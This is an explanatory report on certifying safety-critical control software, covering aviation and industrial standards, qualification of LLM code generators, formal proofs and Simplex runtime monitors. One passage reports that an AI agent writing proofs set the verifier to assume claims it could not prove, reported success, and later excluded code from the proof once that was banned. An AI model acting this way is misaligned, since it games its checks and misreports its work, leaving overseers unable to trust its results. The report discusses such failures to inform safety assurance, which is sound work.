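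Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked for shortcuts, such as removing bugs, recording how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolating. In an earlier experiment, a program gave wrong answers to 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and to 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

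Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. The system then fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If the versions run once a second and each fails independently once in a million runs, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. A language model can write 27 controllers cheaply, but they will probably share some of the model's errors.

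Faster testing helps more today than it did in 1993. Butler and Finelli conceded that testers could measure a slow system's reliability if they could run it much faster than in normal use, but thought this would rarely apply to flight control. But a short controller needs little computing. If 10,000 processors each simulated an aircraft at 1,000 times its real speed, they would cover 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. The resulting failure rate would apply to the real aircraft only if the simulator reproduced rare conditions accurately and in the right proportions, and nobody can confirm that to one part in a billion without an enormous amount of flying.

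Testing can still support weaker claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that it is unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore also argues that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

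A reader's approval doesn't give a failure rate either. Even if reviewers knew they had found 93% of the faults, they would not know how often the rest would cause a failure. A remaining fault might appear on every flight or once in a million years. An authority could instead look at how past approvals turned out, but by the same arithmetic, 3,000 approved controllers without a dangerous fault would show only that fewer than about one approval in 1,000 is wrong.

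### What DO-178C requires at Level A

Aviation authorities ask software developers to follow a demanding process rather than demonstrate a failure rate, because nobody can measure rates that low. The process is usually the one in DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-12C.

In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the standard an acceptable way to comply with the law, "but not the only means". EASA can approve an alternative that gives an equivalent level of software safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has closely matching guidance.

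Engineers first assess what could happen to the aircraft if the software failed. Level A is for software whose failure could cause or contribute to a catastrophe. It has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

Much of the work is establishing traceability. Developers derive high-level software requirements from the aircraft system's requirements, then low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code to a requirement. For the LunarLander program, they would need a requirement behind each height band and speed limit. If they had required the craft to correct its tilt all the way down, they would see from the links that no code did so in the lowest band.

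Constants chosen by an optimiser are hard to trace to a requirement. DO-178C permits requirements that don't follow from a higher one, but developers must justify each one and pass it to the engineers who assess the aircraft's safety. Those engineers may not accept a value such as 0.37 just because it scored best in a simulator.

People then review the requirements, the design and the code. Code reviewers check that each part meets its low-level requirement, follows the project's coding rules and avoids errors such as arithmetic overflow. Human reading is therefore a normal part of the evidence, although the standard doesn't set a reading speed.

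Developers also test the program against its requirements, with both normal and abnormal inputs, and run tests on the type of computer used in flight. They write the tests from the requirements so that they don't copy a mistake in the code into its test. They then measure which parts of the code the tests ran.

### Counting coverage for three conditions

The rule for the wing spoilers in the Warsaw accident, slightly simplified, is a convenient example. Suppose the software extends the spoilers if this decision is true:

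armed AND (weight on both landing gears OR wheels spinning fast)

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations. Statement coverage, which Level C requires, needs each line to run at least once, so one test that extends the spoilers is enough. Decision coverage, for Level B, also needs a test in which the decision is false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For each condition, developers must show that it can change the outcome by itself. Four tests do this here:

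| Test | Armed | Weight on both gears | Wheels spinning fast | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, so they show the effect of arming. Tests 1 and 3 show the effect of weight, and tests 3 and 4 show the effect of wheel speed. A decision with *n* independent conditions usually needs at least *n* + 1 tests. With 20 conditions, that is 21 tests, compared with more than a million to test every combination.

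Coverage analysis would have exposed the dead branch in the best steel-rolling controller, because no test could make that branch run. DO-178C requires developers to remove such code. But testing could easily have missed the controller's stall, since tests can exercise every rule without reaching a thickness at which the controller gets stuck. The spoiler software at Warsaw could also have passed all four tests, because its requirements called for withholding the spoilers in test 3.

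### What a proof can replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how developers can use formal proof as evidence. If they write the requirements in a precise mathematical notation, a proof that one level of requirements follows from another can replace the corresponding review. A proof that code meets its low-level requirements can replace many tests of individual functions. Airbus had already replaced some of these tests with deductive proofs for software on the A380.

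Developers have to justify that the method never proves a false claim and list every assumption it makes. If the proof is about source code, they also have to show that it still holds for the instructions the compiler produces.

When proofs replace tests, measuring which lines the tests ran makes less sense. Under DO-333, developers instead show that the proofs cover each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, that no data affects an output it shouldn't, and that the program has no dead code. Completeness of the requirements is probably the hardest to show, as the missing progress requirement in the steel-rolling audit suggests.

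A proof doesn't replace tests on the real computer, because it cannot establish how the hardware behaves. It also doesn't replace the planning, record-keeping and version control that DO-178C requires, and EASA says applicants should not use the standard's supplements by themselves. EASA also recommends that developers at Levels A and B consider run-time protection, because static analysis alone "may not be appropriate" against errors such as division by zero or timer overflow.

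DO-333 covers whether the software meets its requirements, which may not refer to the plant. The requirement for the machine part might be only the formula for the command, and a proof under DO-333 could show that the code computes that formula. The earlier two-case proof supports a different claim, that the formula is a good requirement. Engineers would present that proof under ARP4754, the guidelines for work on the whole aircraft system.

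### Industrial systems and cars

IEC 61508 covers industrial safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. At the strictest of its four safety integrity levels (SILs), SIL 4, a safety function in continuous use may fail dangerously no more than about once in 100 million hours. Because developers can't show this for software by testing, the standard lists development techniques and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each level. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to explain why. At SIL 4, the highly recommended techniques include static analysis and testing, and assessors should come from an independent organisation.

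ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest). At ASIL D, it sets a numerical target for random hardware failures but not for software faults. At ASIL D, it also "highly recommends" inspection, static analysis and tests based on requirements, but only "recommends" formal verification.

| Standard | Strictest level | MC/DC coverage | Formal proof | Is human review alone enough? |
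|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Level A | Required, unless proofs replace the tests | Optional, under DO-333 | No |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | Highly recommended | Highly recommended for some steps | No |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | Highly recommended | Recommended | No |

An aircraft manufacturer could in theory propose human review alone as an alternative to DO-178C, but it would have to convince the authority that review gives the same safety as review, testing and coverage analysis together. This is implausible, because careful reviewers in the reading experiments regularly missed a fifth or more of the known faults.

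### How the rules treat generated code

Aviation authorities require no special approval for a code generator if people fully check its output. To skip some of those checks, developers must first qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that it is reliable enough for that use. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the same rule for any tool whose output developers accept without full manual verification. DO-330, published alongside DO-178C, describes the qualification process.

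DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the strictest. The table shows which TQL each kind of tool needs at each software level.

| Tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generator whose output people don't fully check | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Verification tool whose results also justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
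| Other verification tool | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The rows differ because a faulty generator can put an error into the aircraft, while a faulty verification tool can only miss one that is already there.

KCG, a generator that translates diagrams from the SCADE design software into C, is qualified for Level A. Its users don't have to review the C code against the diagram, and they can skip some of the tests for translation errors. They still have to review and test the diagram, because the generator will carry any design errors into the code. They also have to test the finished program on the real computer.

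If a code generator is not qualified, every check on its output is still required. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes such checks on automatically generated code for a drone, including coverage measured to Level B and a search for inputs that violate safety properties. The same requirement applies to code from language models. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) ran a static analyser on C++ from popular models, because DO-178C requires developers to define and follow coding rules, whoever writes the code.

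Developers can also leave the generator unqualified and qualify a tool that checks its output. For Level A software, the checking tool needs TQL-4 or TQL-5, whereas the generator would need TQL-1. This approach suits language models because their code is hard to trust and another program can often check it easily.

Qualifying the checker is still laborious. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the verification tool of that name, lists what developers would need before the tool's results could count without independent checks: a document defining what the tool does and what it covers, a plan for verifying it, a procedure for reporting and fixing defects, and controls to ensure that everyone uses the qualified version. A research tool changes often, and each release that alters its capabilities may need qualifying again. The false proofs in the steel-rolling audit show why authorities ask for qualification.

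Similarly, ISO 26262 requires no qualification for a tool that could put a fault into a car if later steps are very likely to catch the fault.

### Could a language model be qualified?

No authority appears to have accepted a language model as a qualified code generator. Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, argues in *AI-Based Tooling* that such models fit the qualification process poorly because their results are approximate and vary from run to run. He also asks how anyone could learn what a model was trained on, estimate its error rate or explain its decisions. He concludes that until the standard changes, "we need a human in the loop".

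Variation between runs is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. An engineer can freeze a model's weights and turn off its random choices so that it gives the same or nearly the same answer to the same prompt. But the model can still make the same mistake each time.

Correct output is much harder to define for a language model than for KCG. KCG's input is a diagram in a language with exact rules, so its developers can state what code each diagram should produce and test whether it does. A request in English to land a spacecraft gently has no single correct translation into code. At TQL-1, the language model's developers would also have to trace the tool's own code back to requirements, but the model's behavior comes from billions of trained numbers that nobody wrote to meet a requirement.

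Even if a foundation model were qualified to generate code, the qualification might not last, because companies now replace their leading models within months. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) says that generating code with these models would require the strictest category of qualification, and that each new version would have to go through the long and expensive process again.

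Developers can still use code written by an unqualified model. Human programmers aren't qualified as tools either, and DO-178C deals with their mistakes by requiring checks on what they produce. A language model saves the work of writing the program but not of checking it, and for Level A software checking is usually by far the larger task.

### Official positions in late 2026

Most new aviation rules on AI concern trained models that run on board or assist people during operations. The neural network that landed the simulated spacecraft would be such a model, but the 59-line program would run as ordinary software, even though a language model wrote it.

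EASA is furthest along with rules for AI in operation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers systems that learn from data and either assist people or work with them. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to public comments and a second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. That June, EASA released draft technical guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

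The FAA has a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* and sponsors research on the subject. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing standards may not be adequate for systems that use AI. The paper considers a hypothetical neural network that uses camera images to help steer a landed aircraft towards the centre of the runway, and assumes the network must meet Level A.

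One approach asks for an argument that the product has three properties. Intent means that its defined behavior is what people need, correctness means that it behaves as defined, and innocuity means that anything extra it contains does no unacceptable harm. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as the basis for an alternative to existing standards, but the report describing them states that it is not FAA policy.

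The SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is still a draft. It covers aircraft systems implemented with machine learning, so it would not directly settle how to treat conventional code that a language model wrote. The two organisations set up a joint committee in 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By June 2026, the expected date was the end of the year, according to slides from *AI-based Tooling* (2026) by ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems.

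Some generated controllers have features of both machine learning and ordinary software. VIPER's decision trees come from machine learning, but the 31-node tree is easy to write as ordinary code. One of the cylinder controllers contains a learned list of weights. Developers of such controllers would have to agree with the authority on which rules apply.

EASA's clearest statement on ordinary code written by AI is in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) writes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if people "fully and independently" verify their outputs. Otherwise, an organisation that relies on an output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper applies the existing principle of DO-330 to AI and presents this as a view of what the rules should do. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial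 Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* list trustworthy AI tools separately from the agency's AI rulemaking.

The FAA does not appear to have published a position on airborne code written by AI. JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026), a consultancy's commentary on aircraft designed with AI, predicts that the agency will treat AI output as design data that must meet the existing requirements. If the agency treats code the same way, DO-178C applies unchanged. Outside aviation, ELISA's slides list a draft standard, ISO 22440, that has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

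A second language model might be able to meet EASA's condition of independent verification, because DO-178C allows a tool to take the place of an independent person. But if developers accept the second model's verdict without checking it, they would have to qualify that model as a verification tool.

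## How are controllers that must never fail protected in practice?

Engineers use two main strategies. One is to prove that the safety-critical part of the software is correct, as they did for a driverless metro line in Paris, Airbus flight controls and the operating-system kernel seL4. The other is to run an unproved controller under a simple monitor that overrides it when safety is at risk. The second strategy suits machine-generated controllers because nobody has to prove anything about the generated code, but it works only if a safe action is always available.

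### Three projects that proved a critical core

| Project | Code covered | What the proof establishes | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Métro line 14 (opened 1998) | 86,000 lines of Ada | The software meets its formal specification | No more than conventional development, according to its builders |
| Airbus A340 flight control (2003) | 132,000 lines of C | The program has no run-time errors, such as overflow | 80 minutes of computing, plus the work of adapting the analyser |
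| seL4 kernel (2009) | 7,500 lines of C | The code always behaves as its specification says | About 25 person-years, including design |

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has no drivers, so its software has to keep the trains apart. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes how the software's developers used the B method, in which programmers prove the software correct as they write it. They begin with a short mathematical statement of what must hold, for example that two trains are never in the same section of track. Then they add detail in stages and prove at each stage that the new version still satisfies the previous one. The last version contains only ordinary instructions, which a tool translates into Ada. The B models for line 14 had 110,000 lines, more than the program itself.

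The line now carries nearly 820,000 passengers each weekday, according to *Ligne 14 Heritage*, a history by RATP, the metro's operator. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) credits the B method with more than 25 years of safe and reliable service, and quotes an RATP manager who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY makes the B tool, so it has an interest in the claim. Even a perfect record would fall far short of showing that the system meets SIL 4. Running 20 hours a day for 25 years adds up to about 180,000 hours. By the formula for failure-free testing, that many hours without a failure would show only that the system fails less than about once in 60,000 hours.

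People still reread the proved software. When RATP automated line 1 with a system developed in the same way, CLEARSY critically reread the B models, the Ada code and the supporting documents, which it calls a second look. Engineers also have to test the brakes, sensors and computers, which the B proofs don't cover.

Airbus proved a weaker property of a larger program. It used an analyser called Astrée, which uses abstract interpretation to show that a C program never divides by zero, overflows or reads outside an array. A program that moves the rudder the wrong way can pass this check, so engineers still have to test what the software does. AbsInt, the company that sells Astrée, says that Airbus went on to use it for several aircraft, including the A380. Cousot (2007), who helped develop Astrée, puts the A380's flight-control software at a million lines.

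Most of the human work with Astrée concerns false alarms. Any alarm could be a real error, so a single unexplained one leaves the proof incomplete. Souyris and Delmas write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that Airbus has to eliminate all false alarms. Astrée's developers first achieved this on the A340 software, according to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. Delmas and Souyris explain in a companion paper, *Astrée*, that the developers must first specialise the analyser for a family of programs, and that its users then tune it for each one. According to Miné and Delmas, certification authorities accept this kind of analysis as reliable evidence, but the industrial tools of the time did not cover concurrent C programs, in which several tasks run at once.

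The seL4 proof covers less code but establishes much more about it. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and devices, so a fault in it can disable everything that runs on top. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, wrote 200,000 lines of proof, about 27 for every line of verified C. The original proof left out 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code, so the group had to rely on testing and review for those. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how the group later extended the proof to the compiled program and to security properties.

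According to slides by NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the group worked, verifying the kernel took 12 person-years and building the proof tools took another 10, while the first C version took two weeks to write. At the same rate per line, verifying a 59-line controller would take one person about five weeks, though this estimate excludes work on the plant, which a kernel proof doesn't need.

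By NICTA's count, testing found 16 errors and verification then found about 460, roughly 300 of them in the design or the specification. Testing lasted only two months, so the comparison is unfair to testing, but the figures show how much of a proof project consists of correcting the design and specification. NICTA put the cost at $6 million, compared with $87 million for a conventional security certification at a high level. This makes the proof look better than it should, because a certificate also covers things like documentation and independent assessment.

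### What AI-assisted proof costs

By 2026, language models had greatly reduced the effort such proofs took in the few projects that measured it. Progress was fast. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that two leading models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, failed to prove a sample theorem from seL4 even after several rounds of error messages. By the autumn, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had used Anthropic's Claude Code to help verify a whole kernel, as they describe in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026).

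Their kernel, xv6, is a teaching system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, about as large as seL4. The proof starts from the compiled bytes and a detailed model of the processor, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. It took 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework, and exposed 11 bugs. If the two researchers had no help and worked on nothing else, they spent a little over half a person-year, compared with the 12 person-years NICTA spent on its kernel alone.

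The two figures measure different things. The xv6 team could build on logics and processor models that did not exist in 2009, and its theorem covers only safety, meaning that it limits what the system may output but doesn't guarantee that it ever outputs anything. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports that agents took 29 calendar days to verify a program that translates code into machine instructions as it runs. The paper warns against comparing calendar days with person-years, because several agents can work at once.

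*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of labour. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, supervised agents that wrote and proved encryption software. Supervising the agent on one module took about six hours, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. The ratio is 40 to 1, or 20 to 1 after counting review and preparation. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. For most modules, the proof rules out only run-time errors, as with Astrée.

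Computing costs are harder to estimate. In *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026) estimate that model fees for seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals would be $0.9 million to $1.8 million. They multiply the number of goals by $12.60, one agent's average cost per problem on other benchmarks. This assumes that the agent would prove every goal, although it solved only 54% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. On problems that both could solve, Xu and colleagues' own agent reduced fees by a factor of 2.3 to 4.7 compared with another agent.

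These projects show what work is left to people. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read their 1.6 million lines of proof, because a proof checker checked them. But they designed the main specifications and abstractions themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. None of the projects verified a physical machine, so they don't show how much less work it now takes to prove a closed loop.

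Philipp's reviewers had to compare the specifications with published standards, and the proofs still missed some faults. In one program, the agent swapped two inputs when it derived an encryption key. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order of the inputs, and the fault appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with an independent program. Reviewers also found that when the agent could not prove some claims, it set the verifier to assume them and reported success. After a new rule banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead.

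### How a monitor overrules an unproved controller

Runtime assurance does not require proving the main controller correct. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a complement to testing and proof, particularly where complete verification is infeasible. The usual design, called Simplex, combines an unproved controller, a safe controller and a monitor that switches between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) calls these the high-performance controller, the high-assurance controller and the decision module.

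The machine part from the earlier proof shows how they work together. Its error follows the rule

*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) + 0.5*u*(*t*) + *w*(*t*)

As before, *w* is at most 0.1 in size, commands lie between −1 and 1, and the error must stay between −2 and 2. The safe controller is the one already proved to keep it there, which sends −2*x* within the motor's limits. At every step:

1. The unproved controller reads *x* and proposes a command *u*.
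2. The monitor calculates where the error could be one step later, which is anywhere from 1.2*x* + 0.5*u* − 0.1 to 1.2*x* + 0.5*u* + 0.1.
3. If all of those values lie between −2 and 2, the motor receives the proposed command.
4. Otherwise, the motor receives the safe controller's command.

Suppose the error is 1.9 and the unproved controller proposes 0. The next error could be as large as 2.28 + 0.1 = 2.38, so the monitor rejects the command and substitutes −1. The next error is then at most 2.28 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.88.

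The error therefore always stays between −2 and 2, whatever the unproved controller does and whether it is a neural network, a 613-line program or a random-number generator. Each command that reaches the motor either passed the monitor's check or came from the safe controller, and both keep the next error in that range. The proof has to cover only the monitor and the safe controller, which together take a few lines of code.

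The monitor restricts the unproved controller only near the limits:

| Present error | Commands that the monitor lets through |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1.17 | Any |
| 1.5 | −1 to 0.2 |
| 1.9 | −1 to −0.76 |
| 2 | Only −1 |

A monitor that waited until the error had passed 2 would act too late, because the motor might then be too weak to bring the part back.

### Trials on a pendulum, a rover and a fighter jet

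Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In the first, a neural network balanced a pole on a motor-driven arm. The safe controller's output was a weighted sum of the measured angles and speeds. The researchers used a model of the arm and pole to estimate the set of states from which this controller could still recover, and gave each state an instability score that reached 1 at the edge of the set. The monitor switched to the safe controller at 1 and back to the network only when the score fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose control of the pole and the safe controller restored its balance.

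This monitor checked only the current state. Nesti and colleagues say that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, but they omitted this because the computer had little time to spare and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. They never saw the omission cause a failure.

Their second system was a rover that drove itself along a corridor. As the rover got closer to an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre per second, and then stopped it. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. The researchers report demonstrations like this one but give no failure rate.

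In a larger trial, a US Air Force pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights of a modified F-16 in September 2024. The human pilot took the place of the unproved controller. At every moment, the software simulated a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and calculated how close the aircraft would come to a limit during it. It then mixed the two commands:

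command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin disappears, so the software takes over gradually.

The aircraft completed all 14 test points. It stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both, and out of a forbidden zone while the pilot tried to roll towards it. The force on the pilot exceeded its limit of 4 g by fractions of a g. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits, and the software sometimes intervened earlier than necessary. These flights show that the method works on a full-size jet, but they didn't test it on a machine-made controller, which might produce commands that no pilot would.

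### Wrong models, bad sensors and missing fallbacks

A monitor's model of the plant can be wrong. The jet exceeded its g-limit because its control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues say a more detailed model or a margin on the command would have prevented this. Any proof about a closed loop also depends on a model of the plant, so this weakness is no reason to prefer proving the main controller over using a monitor. A monitor can also detect some modelling errors during operation. In the example, it predicts an error between 1.68 and 1.88 after the substitution, so a reading of 1.95 would show that the model or the sensor is wrong.

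Sensor errors also weaken the guarantee. If the true error is 2 but the sensor reports 1.9, the monitor accepts a command of −0.76, and the next error can reach 2.12. If designers know that the sensor may be off by 0.1, they can design the monitor for the worst case, so that it accepts only −1 at a reading of 1.9. This doesn't help if the sensor fails completely. Nesti and colleagues therefore used laser distance measurements for the rover's monitor and used the camera, which depends on lighting, only in the unproved part of the system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the approach to perception, with a safety component that works alongside the learned one.

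Some plants have no simple safe action. A rover can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a robot in mid-stride may fall if it freezes. An insulin pump can pause for a short time but not for a day. The fallback only has to work from states the monitor allows, so designers can sometimes solve the problem by restricting the plant to a smaller set of states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing among several safe controllers according to the situation. But if the job requires states from which no controller can keep the plant safe, runtime assurance cannot protect it.

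### Overrides that spoil the job

Interventions can stop a machine from doing its work. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* examines unmanned aircraft whose supervisor takes control to avoid collisions. With a standard learned controller, the rate of success lost to these interruptions was about 0.47. Controllers designed to handle interruptions reduced this rate to between 0.24 and 0.38, which is still high.

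A monitor can also improve performance if the unproved controller is poor. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts at one mission without its monitor and in 19 or 20 with it. The result depends on how often the unproved controller approaches unsafe behavior, so the number of interventions is a useful measure of its quality.

Designers can reduce needless interventions by proving a larger safe set. If the designers had proved the machine part safe only between −1.5 and 1.5 and used that range in the monitor, the unproved controller would have been free to issue any command only up to an error of 0.75, instead of about 1.17. Jäger and colleagues identify the size of the proved safe set as the main limit on Simplex. Monitors that adjust every command slightly avoid abrupt switches, but Jäger and colleagues say they can make the commands change rapidly back and forth, or chatter.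 With blending, Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the jet's bobbing only by giving the pilot less control or using a more aggressive backup manoeuvre.

Even a perfect monitor doesn't ensure progress. With no disturbance, it would let an unproved controller hold the part at 1.9 forever by sending −0.76 at every step. The steel-rolling controller that stopped 3.4 mm short would also have satisfied a monitor for its three safety limits. Designers can add a second trigger, for example one that switches to a different controller if a pass leaves the slab unchanged. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work has concentrated on local safety, such as avoiding collisions. It proposes checking whether each high-level command leaves the vehicle enough budget to reach its remaining checkpoints.

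### What people review in a monitored system

Reviewers of a monitored controller can leave the generated code out of the safety argument, though they may still read it to judge whether it will do its job. They have to check the monitor, the safe controller and the assumptions behind both. For the machine part, they need to ask who measured the 1.2 and the 0.5, whether the disturbance can ever exceed 0.1, and whether 2 is the right limit. They also have to confirm that the unproved controller cannot bypass or delay the monitor. Nesti and colleagues ran the two sides in separate virtual machines, and cite an earlier project that used seL4 to separate trusted from untrusted software on drones.

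Such a review could find a weak assumption in the rover's speed zones. Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment and checked the forward ones at about 3 metres per second, the rover's top speed. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor was narrow and wider zones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe partly because the neural network never commanded more than 1 metre per second. But in a simulated cyberattack they doubled the network's output, so the side zones depended on a limit that the untrusted part of the system could break. The rover still finished the course without a safety stop, but it weaved more than usual and came closer to the walls.
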